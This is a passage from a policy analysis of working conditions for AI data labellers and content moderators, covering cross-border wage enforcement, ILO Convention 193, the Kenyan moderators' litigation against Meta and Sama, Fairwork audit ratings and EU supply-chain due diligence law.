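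Courts in many countries refuse to collect another state's fines but will enforce its judgments in ordinary claims for money. California, where several labelling vendors are based, makes this distinction in its law on foreign judgments. A Philippine judgment for unpaid wages would therefore be more likely to be enforced there than a Philippine fine, although the California court would check that the Philippine court had jurisdiction over the platform and that the platform was properly notified of the case.

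An inspectorate trying to recover money from abroad should probably concentrate on back pay. German law is a useful model because it lets the state sue in its own name for money a business owes a homeworker. The $26 weekly shortfall in Case A comes to $1,300 over 50 weeks, too little to justify hiring a lawyer in California. If the platform owed the same amount to 2,000 labellers, the state could sue for $2.6 million.

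A government could also threaten to block the platform's website. The threat might get a quick response, but if the site were blocked, the labellers would be the first to lose income, so it makes sense only as a last resort.

Convention 193 adds little to these powers. Article 22 requires states to have mechanisms for enforcing national law, but it does not mention inspectors, access to foreign records or cooperation between countries. Article 24 is more useful because it covers platform workers who work in a state's territory as well as platforms that operate there. A platform without an office in the Philippines could argue that it does not operate in the country, but it could hardly deny that its labellers work there.

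There are few public examples of labour authorities acting against labelling firms. In 2024, the US Department of Labor began investigating whether Scale AI complied with federal wage law, but it had dropped the case by May 2025. Even a successful investigation would not have helped the labeller in Case A, because the federal minimum wage does not apply to work done in a foreign country.

### Whose law governs the contract

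Platforms often choose the law of the place where they are headquartered to govern their terms. Under Article 19 of Convention 193, the law of the country where the work is performed should "preferably" govern a platform worker's terms, unless national laws or international agreements provide otherwise. The article adds "taking into account the contractual arrangements". For Case A, the preferred law is Philippine law.

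An earlier version of the article did not include the word "preferably" or refer to contracts. Tripathy considers the change a loss and fears that platforms could use their contracts to override local protections. De Stefano replies that contractual arrangements are only one part of the assessment, so a clause written by the platform cannot be decisive. The spokespersons also settled this article in private, so little on record shows what they intended.

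The wording of Article 19 favours De Stefano, since it lists national laws and international agreements as exceptions but not contracts. Yet the exception for national laws may matter more than the phrase that worries Tripathy. Many countries let the parties to an ordinary commercial contract choose which law applies. If a self-employed labeller's contract counts as commercial, national law may uphold the platform's choice of law, and Article 19 would allow this.

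Employees generally have better protection. Under EU rules, for example, an employer cannot remove an employee's mandatory protections, usually those of the country where she works, by choosing foreign law in the contract. De Stefano points out that these rules may not cover the self-employed. The labeller in Case A could therefore need Philippine law to show that she is an employee, but have to be an employee to be sure that Philippine law applies. A state could prevent this by applying its own rules on employment status to everyone who works in its territory, whatever their contract says.

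De Stefano interprets "preferably" as leaving room for another country's law if that country has a close enough connection to the work and its law protects the labeller better. This could occasionally help her, but the law the platform chooses may offer her nothing. For example, a clause that applies the law of a US state would not entitle a labeller in Manila to the US minimum wage.

### Small claims and distant tribunals

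A contract may also send disputes to a foreign court or to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Arbitration can be quicker than court, and some platforms pay most of the fees. It becomes a serious obstacle when the worker has to pay in advance or argue the case abroad.

Uber's old contract with its Canadian drivers required arbitration under Dutch law in the Netherlands, with fees of about $14,500 to start a case. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the clause was invalid because it made a driver's rights practically impossible to enforce. For a labeller who is owed $1,300, such a fee would be more than 11 times her claim. Even if she won, she would lose money unless the arbitrator ordered the platform to repay her costs.

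Article 21 of Convention 193 requires states to ensure "easy access to safe, fair and effective dispute resolution mechanisms" and to effective remedies. It applies to platforms as well as workers, although workers' delegates wanted the reference to platforms removed. De Stefano argues that states must read Articles 19 and 21 together. On this view, a court should not enforce a clause that requires a labeller to use a distant tribunal at a cost disproportionate to her claim.

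This is the more sensible reading, because a remedy that costs more than it recovers is not effective. But Article 21 does not mention arbitration, and a platform could argue that its own procedure is cheap, fair and available online. A national rule would be more reliable. For instance, it could let labellers sue where they live and make clauses requiring a foreign court or arbitrator unenforceable against them. De Stefano suggests similar rules, and Convention 193 would not prevent states from adopting them.

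Labellers can also reduce the cost by claiming together. Arbitration clauses often forbid this, but many individual claims can be expensive for the platform too. In February 2020, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its contract required. The company's fees came to roughly $9.5 million. Labellers would find this tactic harder because they are spread over many countries and often do not know one another.

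### Kenyan content moderators against Meta

The most important litigation over outsourced data work is in Kenya, and content moderators brought it. Moderators decide which social network posts stay up, while labellers produce or check data for AI systems, but the jobs overlap and some people do both. The dispute also matters to labellers because it concerns whether a foreign technology company is responsible for people its vendor employs. The moderators worked in an office in Nairobi, so their situation is closest to Case B.

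Daniel Motaung, a South African, filed the first suit in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court on 10 May 2022. *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, a case file from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the case. The vendor Sama recruited him in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to his lawyers, Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn of disturbing content. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. He tried to form a union and lost his job soon afterwards. Sama denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

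Motaung wants compensation, and he wants outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees. Meta replied that it had never employed him and that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over a company not registered in Kenya. In February 2023 the court refused to remove Meta from the case. Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that the judge was persuaded partly by Meta's business in Kenya, where it offers its products to the public and earns advertising revenue. But Motaung did not get permission to serve the court papers on Meta abroad until January 2024, 20 months after he filed the case.

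A second group, of 183 to 186 people depending on the source, sued in March 2023, after Sama had decided to stop moderating content. They claimed that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta had told its next vendor, Majorel, not to hire them. This time a judge allowed them to serve Meta in the United States within days. Many of them came from other African countries and faced deportation once their jobs ended, which could have prevented them from pursuing the case. The court ordered that their immigration status be preserved and that Sama keep paying them, according to BHRRC's *Kenya*.

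On 2 June 2023, the court went further and, according to Nothias, held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", in part because they reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. It ordered Sama to continue paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mc Laughlin (2023) notes in *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* that the court also told Kenya's government ministries, which had not taken part in the case, to review the law on digital work. These were interim orders, meant to protect the moderators until a full trial, so the final judgment could still find that Meta was not their employer.

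The orders were difficult to enforce. The moderators said the pay never arrived, and asked the court to hold Meta and its contractors in contempt. In December 2023 the judge refused because he thought the companies had believed they were acting lawfully, according to DW's *Kenya*. Mediation under a former chief justice had already failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of using it to gain time.

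Meta also appealed on jurisdiction in both cases and lost in September 2024. It then asked the labour court to suspend the moderators' case while it went to the Supreme Court, but the judge declined, according to Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. The labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, according to Capital FM (2026). In April it ordered several witnesses to appear for cross-examination on disputed statements. They include people who had given evidence for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). An inspector's account of a workplace may therefore become part of the dispute.

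By mid-November 2026, four and a half years after Motaung filed his suit, the moderators were still waiting for compensation. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was calling for them to receive it and for tighter regulation of outsourcing firms (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

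Reports differ widely on how much the larger group is claiming. AP gives $1.6 billion, while Nation.Africa gives 25.9 billion shillings (about $200 million). The lower figure seems more plausible, since it works out at about 139 million shillings per claimant, close to the claim in the newer suit. The $1.6 billion may come from a separate case against Meta over violence in Ethiopia, in which the petitioners want a fund of 1.6 billion for victims of hateful posts.

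### What the Kenyan rulings mean for labellers

The Kenyan courts have relied on two connections between Meta and the moderators. The first is Meta's business with Kenyan users. An AI developer that sells chatbot subscriptions in Kenya has a similar connection, but a start-up that trains warehouse robots for American clients does not. The second is control through software. A labeller in Case B who works in the AI developer's own system could use this argument, but one who works in the vendor's system would need other evidence of control, such as instructions or time limits set by the developer.

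The argument would be weaker in Cases A and C, even in a Kenyan court. Both women work from home, and neither has an employment contract with the vendor. The labeller in Case C may also be unable to prove which developer's data she worked on.

Suing only the vendor is simpler but may recover less money. A vendor that loses a major client, as Sama did when Meta ended its contract in 2026, may be unable to pay a large judgment.

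Two other Kenyan rulings from 2026 could help the labeller in Case B without involving the AI developer. On 24 July the Court of Appeal held that employers cannot use repeated short-term contracts to deny workers their statutory rights when the job is really permanent. The case concerned Embu County's staff, but *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers* (Kamau, 2026) reports that the court looked at the reality of the work, not the wording of the contract. A labeller whose vendor keeps renewing her five-month contract could make the same argument. If the vendor lets her go after her first contract, the ruling may not help her.

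Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that another court recognised outsourced workers' right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. The ruling is more useful to outsourced staff who work alongside a client's own employees, as in a factory, than to those in a vendor's office with no collective agreement.

The government's attitude may also affect enforcement. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side. Inspectors may find it hard to pursue a vendor if their government is trying to attract the vendor's clients.

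### American claims against Facebook and the vendors

American moderators have recovered money from a buyer. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a Californian suit over psychological harm to moderators employed by its vendors. The settlement covered about 11,250 people in four US states and guaranteed each of them at least $1,000. The average was roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether Facebook was their employer.

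American labellers have mostly sued vendors. In December 2024 a former worker, Steve McKinney, brought a proposed class action against Scale AI in San Francisco, claiming it had misclassified labellers as contractors and underpaid them. In January 2025 another worker made similar claims, and six people sued Scale AI in federal court over psychological harm, saying it had exposed them to disturbing material without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 a labeller sued Surge AI, which recruits through a platform called DataAnnotation, over contractor status and unpaid training. Mercor has also faced claims about contractor status.

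These suits rely heavily on Californian law, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. This is difficult for a labelling vendor to prove because it sells labelling. A labeller in California can use this presumption, but the woman in Case A probably cannot, even if she does the same tasks on the same platform, because California's wage laws generally protect work done in California.

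## Decent-work audits and certification of labelling firms

A decent-work audit compares a firm's pay, hours, contracts, safety and treatment of workers with a published standard. A Californian AI developer can ask an auditor to check how its vendor pays a labeller in Manila, even where wage law does not apply abroad. The auditor has no legal power to enter the firm's premises or demand records, and gets access because the firm agrees, often to keep a client.

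### How an audit works

Clothing and electronics factories have gone through such audits since the 1990s. The American non-profit Social Accountability International first published SA8000, a widely used general standard, in 1997. The 2014 edition covers child labour, forced labour, safety, the right to organise, discrimination, discipline, hours and pay. It limits the normal week to 48 hours and overtime to 12 hours a week, and requires a living wage, meaning enough pay for a basic but decent standard of living.

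The employer hires and pays an accredited certification firm. Auditors tour the site, compare contracts with time records and payslips, and interview managers and a sample of workers. The employer must correct any serious breach before it can get a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and auditors carry out further checks during that time. An employer that fails the audit pays no fine but may lose customers who require the certificate.

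This could work for the Nairobi office in Case B. It is less suited to Cases A and C, where the women work at home and there is no site to tour.

Fairwork, the research project that assessed Sama, developed its standards for digital work. Its researchers combine public documents, evidence from managers and confidential accounts from workers, whom they pay for their time. Reviewers from outside the research team score the evidence separately. The firm then sees a provisional score and can send more evidence or earn points by changing its policies before the score becomes final. Much of Fairwork's influence comes from this last stage.

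### Fairwork's principles and scores

The current Fairwork principles for AI supply chains took effect in November 2025. Each of the five is worth two points.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | The local minimum wage for all hours | A living wage |
| Fair conditions | Safe work, with limits on hours | Paid leave and health cover |
| Fair contracts | Clear terms under local law | Secure employment |
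| Fair management | Protection from harassment, and a right to appeal | Explanations of automated decisions, and limits on surveillance |
| Fair representation | Freedom to organise | A role in governance, or steps towards a collective agreement |

A firm can earn the second point only if it has the first. A missing point means Fairwork lacked enough evidence to award it, so the firm may still meet the standard.

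Fairwork defines working time broadly to include waiting that the worker cannot control, compulsory training and eligibility tests. Its standard would require a vendor to pay a part-timer for her waiting time even if every full-timer also waited unpaid, which Convention 175 does not require.

Fairwork's separate principles for online platforms are less demanding on pay. The first point requires payment for all completed work, and the second requires most workers to earn at least the local minimum wage. A platform could therefore earn both points while a large minority of its labellers earned less than the minimum.

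In its latest ratings of online platforms, Fairwork (2025) scored 16 companies and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Remotasks, the Scale AI platform that resembles the one in Case A, got two points out of ten. Appen's platform got three, Clickworker one, and Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers none. Two freelance marketplaces and a translation platform got the top score of eight.

The platforms had made 56 changes since the previous ratings in 2023. Remotasks, for example, began paying labellers for the time they spend loading and reviewing tasks before annotating. If the rate stays the same, a labeller who spends five minutes on this for every 25 minutes of annotation earns a fifth more.

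Other changes may exist only in written policy. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from one point to eight after rewriting its terms of service, but Fairwork cautions that someone still needs to check whether workers benefit. Across all the platforms, 40 per cent of surveyed workers did not know about any appeal process, although half the platforms had earned the point for having one. Fairwork estimates that the 56 changes will affect about two million workers, but this forecast counts the people the new policies cover and does not show whether their pay will rise.

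### Four labelling firms

Fairwork has also assessed four firms that label data outside the large platforms.

| Firm | Workers assessed | Score out of 10 | Changes made or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the Loop | Direct workers in Bulgaria and subcontracted workers abroad | 6 | 14 |
| Sama | Office workers in Kenya and Uganda | 3 | 22 |
| Appen | Office workers in Imus, the Philippines | 4 | 15 |
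| Tinkogroup | About 55 remote contractors, mostly in Ukraine | Not published | 15 |

Sama is the only one of the four to have had a follow-up assessment. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, a worker in the first assessment, in 2023, described working from 7.40 am to 6 pm, seven days a week, and said she had received no overtime pay for three months. Sama initially scored zero, then made 24 commitments and finished with five points. Two years later, there were seven commitments that Fairwork could not confirm Sama had kept, and the score fell to three. In 2025 Fairwork stopped giving points for promises that had not yet led to changes, so the lower score does not prove that conditions got worse.

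Some of Sama's changes clearly benefit workers. It now counts compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and delays beyond a worker's control as paid time. Other changes are small, such as the 2.3 per cent rise in the lowest monthly salary in Kenya, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings. Workers could still be "benched" between contracts, which means waiting without pay for a renewal that may never come.

The Appen office is close to Case B. Fairwork (2025) found that when a client sends less work, Appen can put staff on "mandatory time off" without pay. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but one annotator recalled it lasting months. During the assessment, Appen stopped using a screen-monitoring tool and set up a monthly workers' forum. Appen got no points for conditions or contracts, whereas Sama got one for each. A labeller who mainly wants a secure contract might therefore be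 better off at Sama, even though Sama's total score is lower.

Tinkogroup's workers are more like the labeller in Case A, though most work 30 to 40 hours a week. They earn an average of about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, roughly twice the Ukrainian minimum wage but below estimates of a living wage. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) reports that the firm's changes include a right to refuse disturbing tasks and limits on exposure to them. But its workers still have no paid leave. After three years they can ask for a review of their contractor status, but Tinkogroup does not have to agree and can withdraw the policy at any time.

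Other certificates can give a very different impression of the same firm. Sama is also a B Corp, a label for companies that meet broad social and environmental standards. AI News' *Sama Earns B Corp Recertification, Releases 2024 Impact Report* gives its score as 118.4, up from 98.5 in 2020. The two results are compatible because the B Corp score covers much more than working conditions, but a buyer who saw only that score would not learn about benching.

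### Certifying the buyer

Fairwork now sells certification to the companies that buy data work. According to Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI*, an AI developer must identify its suppliers for a defined project and let researchers contact their workers. If it accepts the findings and a binding plan to correct problems, it gets the "Onboard" level for 12 months. The higher level, "Endorsed", requires evidence that workers' conditions have improved. An AI developer could therefore display the Onboard mark while its labellers still earned less than a living wage.

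The stages before a decision take 23 to 40 weeks in total if Fairwork completes them in sequence. The six-week ranking order described earlier would end well before then, so certification makes more sense for repeated orders than for a single one.

The developer pays a fee that depends on the number of suppliers and countries. It can keep the audit report private, according to Fairwork's *Certification FAQs*. By contrast, Fairwork took no money from Sama for its assessment of the company, and the German development ministry has funded Fairwork's research. Fairwork published its findings even though Sama had refused access to its offices. Certification gives researchers better access, but the public and the labellers may learn less from it.

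### The Partnership on AI's advice to buyers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI developers, advises buyers but does not audit anyone. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) recommend that buyers pay a living wage, test each project on a small group first, choose suitable workers, write clear instructions, and let workers ask questions or contest rejections. The guidelines also recommend paying for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud.

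For piecework, the trial run supplies the number of tasks:

rate per task = hourly living wage ÷ tasks per hour, including time for instructions, training and review

Suppose the living wage is $3 an hour and labellers complete 40 tasks an hour, but only 30 once this extra time is included. The rate per task should then be ten cents instead of seven and a half. Unlike the Ethical Trading Initiative's method, the formula has no margin for slower workers.

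A companion document, Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), lists questions for a buyer to ask a vendor, including whether the vendor ever withholds wages, whether workers can decline a sudden increase in hours, who pays for better conditions, and what penalty applies if the vendor breaks its promises. The last two are particularly useful because auditors often examine a vendor without asking whether the client pays enough for it to comply.

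The 2024 guidance was a draft for public comment and included no model answers. Partnership on AI wrote in its *Public Comment* form that it was wary of setting "an arbitrary ceiling" when vendors' business models vary so much. Without model answers, however, a vendor could answer every question badly and still not fail.

### Audit criteria and treaty duties

Fairwork's criteria overlap with the three Conventions, but they apply to firms, while the treaties bind states.

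| Subject | What Fairwork asks of the firm | Closest duty on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Minimum wage for all working time, then a living wage | 193: sums due in full, and a minimum wage for employees; 177: promotion of equal treatment |
| Part-time pay | No comparison with full-timers | 175: the full-timer's basic rate, in proportion |
| Leave | Paid leave for all workers | 175: equivalent conditions, subject to thresholds |
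| Safety | Protection from strain and traumatic content | 193: prevention of harm; 177: safety laws adapted to home work; 175: the same protection as full-timers |
| Employment status | The same standards whatever the status | 193: measures to ensure correct status |
| Automated decisions | Explanation and appeal | 193: explanation and review |
| Organising | Written willingness to bargain | 175 and 193: protection of the right to organise; 177: promotion of equal treatment |
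| Subcontracting | Monitoring of subcontractors | 177 and 193: a division of responsibility with intermediaries |

Fairwork sets higher standards than the treaties on pay, leave and mental health, but lower ones on part-time work. A vendor could pay full-timers $3 an hour and part-timers $2.50 and still earn both pay points if both rates exceeded the living wage. Fairwork does not require firms to reclassify contractors as employees, although it expects firms to offer them permanent contracts after three years.

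An auditor can read contracts, compare payments with task logs and check whether a vendor pays social security contributions, but cannot create a missing sickness insurance scheme, write a national policy on home work or give labellers the right to sue for the minimum wage. At most, an audit may lead a firm to put a promise in its contracts that a court might enforce. Tinkogroup's service agreement now confirms that workers are entitled to payment for work done before termination, which protects them better than a policy the company can withdraw.

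### Whether audits improve conditions

No study appears to have compared workers at audited labelling firms with similar workers at unaudited ones. Better evidence from clothing factories suggests that audits alone achieve little.

Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT, and two colleagues analysed Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Conditions improved at some factories but stayed the same or got worse at many others. Improvement was more likely where Nike also helped suppliers to schedule work and raise quality. In a later study of about 300 Nike suppliers in 11 developing countries, Locke and others found that adopting more efficient production methods reduced failures on pay and hours by 15 percentage points but did not improve health and safety. An AI developer might do the equivalent for labelling firms by sending work at a steady rate and no longer changing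 its guidelines partway through a job.

Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested enforcement more directly in an experiment with 84 garment factories in Bangladesh. In factories chosen at random, international brands enforced a law on joint safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance and some measures of safety improved modestly, with no sign of harm to wages or employment. This is good evidence that buyers can make suppliers obey a specific law, but the experiment covered large factories whose buyers acted together.

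Audit results also depend on who pays. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. This might be partly because poorer factories are less likely to pay for their own audits, but an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the finding. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of 473 industrial plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. AI developers could copy this system by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors to their vendors.

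### How audits miss problems

In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received an SA8000 certificate. Weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A labelling office can also prepare for an announced visit, for example by relaxing its targets that week. Computer logs are harder to alter, but they can mislead too. On some Appen projects, the system records idle time after two minutes without activity. One annotator said that workers asked colleagues to click their mouse while they went to the toilet. An auditor relying on the log would see these breaks as work.

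Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations professor at Cornell, analysed more than 40,000 factory audits and found that about 45 per cent relied on false or unreliable information. Managers may also coach workers or choose whom auditors interview. At Sama, Fairwork avoided this by finding its 32 interviewees through unions, worker groups and social media, though people with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. Appen's managers emailed the survey invitation to staff, but workers gave the researchers private contact details. About nine per cent of the workforce replied. Interviewees are harder to keep anonymous in a small firm such as Tinkogroup, where managers might guess which eight of their 55 contractors gave interviews.

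Fairwork's assessment of Sama left out its workers in India, who make up about one per cent of its workforce and are engaged through another company. The gap is wider for buyers such as Google and Microsoft, because a certificate for one project with one vendor would provide little information about the many other vendors that SOMO links to each of them.

An auditor usually chooses interviewees from the vendor's records, which may not include homeworkers such as the labeller in Case C. Fairwork expects vendors to monitor subcontractors, but this is one of several conditions for the second contracts point, so a vendor that ignores it loses at most one point in ten. Auditors can look further with the vendor's help. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Humans in the Loop works through charities and small firms in western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa,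 and had not monitored them reliably. Humans in the Loop put the researchers in touch with these partners so that they could gather evidence and find workers, but a vendor hiding its subcontractors would not do that.

### What audits can do without a treaty

Despite these faults, an audit can cover labellers whose governments have not ratified any of the relevant conventions. The same standard can apply in Manila, Nairobi and Mumbai, and to contractors as well as employees. Audits can also bring changes quickly. Appen made its 15 changes in about a year, whereas Convention 193 is at least a year from binding any state. Labellers who need paid waiting time or fewer violent images now may have no protection other than a promise from the vendor.

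One objection to audits and certification is that they protect workers only as long as buyers care about the results. A vendor that scores three out of ten loses little if its clients keep sending orders. If the clients leave, its workers may lose their jobs, and the next vendor may be worse. A good score does not guarantee orders either, so a vendor that raises pay risks losing work to a cheaper rival. Buyers do not yet seem to care much. CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About* reports that the consultancy BSR and the Partnership on AI found corporate awareness and good practice "still nascent".

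An audit is most useful when someone other than the buyer can act on its findings. A union could use the pay records in a negotiation, or a labour inspector could open a case, but only if the report is not confidential.

### Australia's Homeworkers' Code of Practice

In the 1990s, the textile union and employers' groups in Australia's clothing industry agreed on a voluntary scheme called the Homeworkers' Code of Practice. Ethical Clothing Australia, a body with representatives from both sides, accredits firms that comply with it.

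A clothing firm that wants accreditation from Ethical Clothing Australia must disclose everyone in Australia who cuts, sews or finishes its garments, including subcontractors and homeworkers. Union officers then check pay and records throughout the supply chain and contact the homeworkers. The firm must correct any breaches before it can use the label, and renew its accreditation every year. Retailers can sign a separate part of the code, which requires them to tell the union who supplies them.

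The union's role addresses several of the usual audit failures. Its officers can find homeworkers whom a firm has not listed by using the order calculations and home visits described earlier, and they return after the audit because the union represents these workers. If a firm leaves the scheme, the union keeps its legal powers and homeworkers can still claim their wages. However, the code is voluntary and covers only work done in Australia. The union also has an interest in finding breaches and recruiting members, though employers help run the scheme, which provides some balance.

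A similar code for data labelling would require the vendor in Case C to name its subcontractors and their labellers, and to let an Indian union check the list and visit the women. The Australian union can follow a garment through the whole domestic chain, but a single labelling order may involve India, Kenya and the Philippines. Unions or workers' groups in each country would have to share the checking, and the AI developer would have to pay for it without choosing who does it.

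## Legal and negotiated duties on AI developers as buyers

Due diligence laws can bind an AI developer even if it has joined no voluntary scheme and its home country has ratified none of the three Conventions. These laws require large companies to look for harm to people in their supply chains, try to prevent it and help put it right. Whether a law applies depends on a company's size and on where it is based or sells, so a developer in San Francisco can have duties under European law that concern a labeller in Manila.

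### Four European laws

The widest of these laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024). In *The EU Supply Chain Directive* (June 2024), Grabosch called it a paradigm shift and expected supervision from 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of turnover. In February 2026 the European Union weakened it with *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which postponed the start to 2029, capped fines at 3 per cent and raised the size thresholds. France, Germany and Norway already have laws of their own.

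| | EU | France | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | EU firms with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover; foreign firms with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Firms based in France with 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide | Firms with a seat or branch in Germany and 1,000 employees there | Firms based or taxed in Norway that, as adopted, pass two of three tests: 50 employees, 70 million kroner in sales, 35 million in assets |
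| Bought-in services | Yes | Yes, in an established business relationship | Yes, but indirect suppliers only after signs of a breach | Yes |
| Start | 26 July 2029 | 2017 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Authority | At least one in each EU state | None; unions and others go to court in Paris | BAFA, a federal office | The Consumer Authority |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Court orders backed by periodic payments | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover for larger firms | Fines |
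| Can a worker sue? | Only if national law allows it | Yes, under ordinary negligence law | The act creates no new claim | The act creates no claim |

The French law relies on unions and campaigners, who can give a company formal notice that its plan for preventing harm is inadequate and go to court three months later. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, gave such notice to the outsourcing firm Teleperformance in 2019. In 2023 the Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve how its plan dealt with subcontractors, but left the specific measures to the company. A court might similarly order a French buyer of labelled data to check its subcontractors without telling it what to pay.

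Under Norway's act, anyone can write to a covered company and ask how it handles labour risks in a particular product or service, and the company normally has three weeks to reply. Labellers' unions could use this unusual right to ask Microsoft's Norwegian subsidiary, for instance, who labels the data behind its AI products, and the subsidiary would find the question hard to ignore.

In Germany, by contrast, the cabinet approved a bill in September 2025 to abolish companies' reporting duty and reserve fines for serious breaches. The amended EU Directive lets France and Germany narrow their existing laws to match it.

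### What the EU Directive could do in Cases A, B and C

The Directive covers a company's "chain of activities", which includes the work of suppliers that help develop a product or service. Labelling data for a chatbot fits that description. The chain also includes indirect business partners, so in Case C it covers the subcontractor as well as the vendor.

Its list of rights is better for labellers than Convention 193 in one respect, because it includes an adequate living wage for employees and an adequate living *income* for the self-employed. A platform's low task rates could therefore count as harm to the contractor in Case A, even if no minimum wage applies to her. The list names eight ILO Conventions, on subjects such as forced labour and the right to organise, but not Conventions 175, 177 or 193. The European Commission can add a treaty only after all 27 EU states have ratified it, which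 is unlikely to happen soon for any of these three.

Suppose a developer covered by the Directive buys labels from the platform in Case A. Using information it can reasonably obtain, it must first identify the parts of its supply chain where serious harm is most likely, then investigate those parts in depth. If it finds that the labeller earns too little to live on, it must take appropriate measures, which can include changing its purchasing practices, for example by paying more per task or allowing more time. But the Directive requires reasonable efforts and does not guarantee results, so the labeller cannot demand a particular rate.

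The labeller in Case C is easier to miss. The developer may ask a vendor with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get that information elsewhere. If harm seems equally likely in several places, the developer may start with its direct suppliers. It faces no penalty for failing to find a particular abuse after a proper search, and a subcontractor with nothing in writing is hard to find. But a developer that already knows of the risk cannot easily claim ignorance. Silva notes that Microsoft identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions in its own assessment of its AI supply chain.

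A labeller or her union can complain to the developer or send evidence to the supervisory authority. The authority can investigate and impose a fine, but the fine does not go to the labeller. For a developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million.

The European Union's amendments made compensation harder to get by deleting three provisions of the original Directive. These provisions created a common right to sue, required states to let unions bring cases for victims, and required EU states to apply the Directive's liability rules even where foreign law would otherwise govern the claim. Under the EU's general rules, the law of the country where the damage occurred usually governs such a claim. A labeller who sued in Berlin over harm in Manila might therefore have to rely on Philippine law, which has no equivalent due diligence duty. If she won under national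 law, the Directive would entitle her to full compensation.

The amended text also generally stops EU states from adding to the main due diligence duties, but it allows more specific rules for particular products, services or situations. A state could argue that a law requiring buyers of labelled data to disclose their subcontractors is such a rule.

### Which companies are large enough

A company must meet the thresholds for two consecutive financial years. The results below are estimates because not all companies publish their EU turnover.

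| Company | Role | Covered from 2029? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | AI developers | Almost certainly | EU sales far above €1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | AI developers | Probably | Fast-growing sales, including in the EU |
| Mistral | AI developer | Not at its present size | A French firm with far fewer than 5,000 employees |
| Teleperformance | Vendor | Yes | A French firm with hundreds of thousands of employees |
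| GlobalLogic | Vendor | Probably, through its parent | Hitachi has large sales in the EU |
| Sama, Mercor | Vendors | Probably not | EU sales likely to be too low |

A non-EU developer that makes 15 per cent of its sales in the EU reaches the turnover threshold with €10 billion in worldwide turnover. The employee threshold applies only to EU companies, so an American developer with €2 billion in EU sales and 3,000 employees is covered, while a French one with the same figures is not. Because the test is turnover, a developer that gives its models away can have millions of European users and no duties.

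Vendors too small to have these duties themselves can still be affected through their clients. Sama is probably one of them, but Google's duties would extend to Sama if it labelled Google's data. Meta's 49 per cent stake in Scale AI probably does not make Scale AI a subsidiary, since that requires control, but Meta would still have duties towards Scale AI's labellers when it bought their work.

The other three laws cover fewer of these purchases. The French law applies to Teleperformance, but probably not to an American developer that buys labels through a company outside France. The German act is more likely to cover a carmaker that buys labelled road images. A German subsidiary of an American developer may have more than 1,000 employees, but if the parent buys the labels, the subsidiary can argue that they are not part of its supply chain.

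### Complaints under the OECD Guidelines

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises that ask companies to respect workers' rights and carry out due diligence. OECD Watch's *The OECD Guidelines and workers rights* explains that the Guidelines do not bind companies, but that governments which follow them must set up a complaints body called a National Contact Point. The OECD counts 52 countries with one, including the United States, so a union could file a complaint against a Californian developer.

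The best test so far is a complaint that UNI and four French unions filed against Teleperformance in April 2020 over conditions in ten countries. It concerned call centres during the pandemic, not labelling, but such offices resemble the one in Case B. The unions alleged that workers in India and the Philippines were sleeping on mattresses at their workplaces, and that managers had dismissed people for union activity. Teleperformance denied the allegations.

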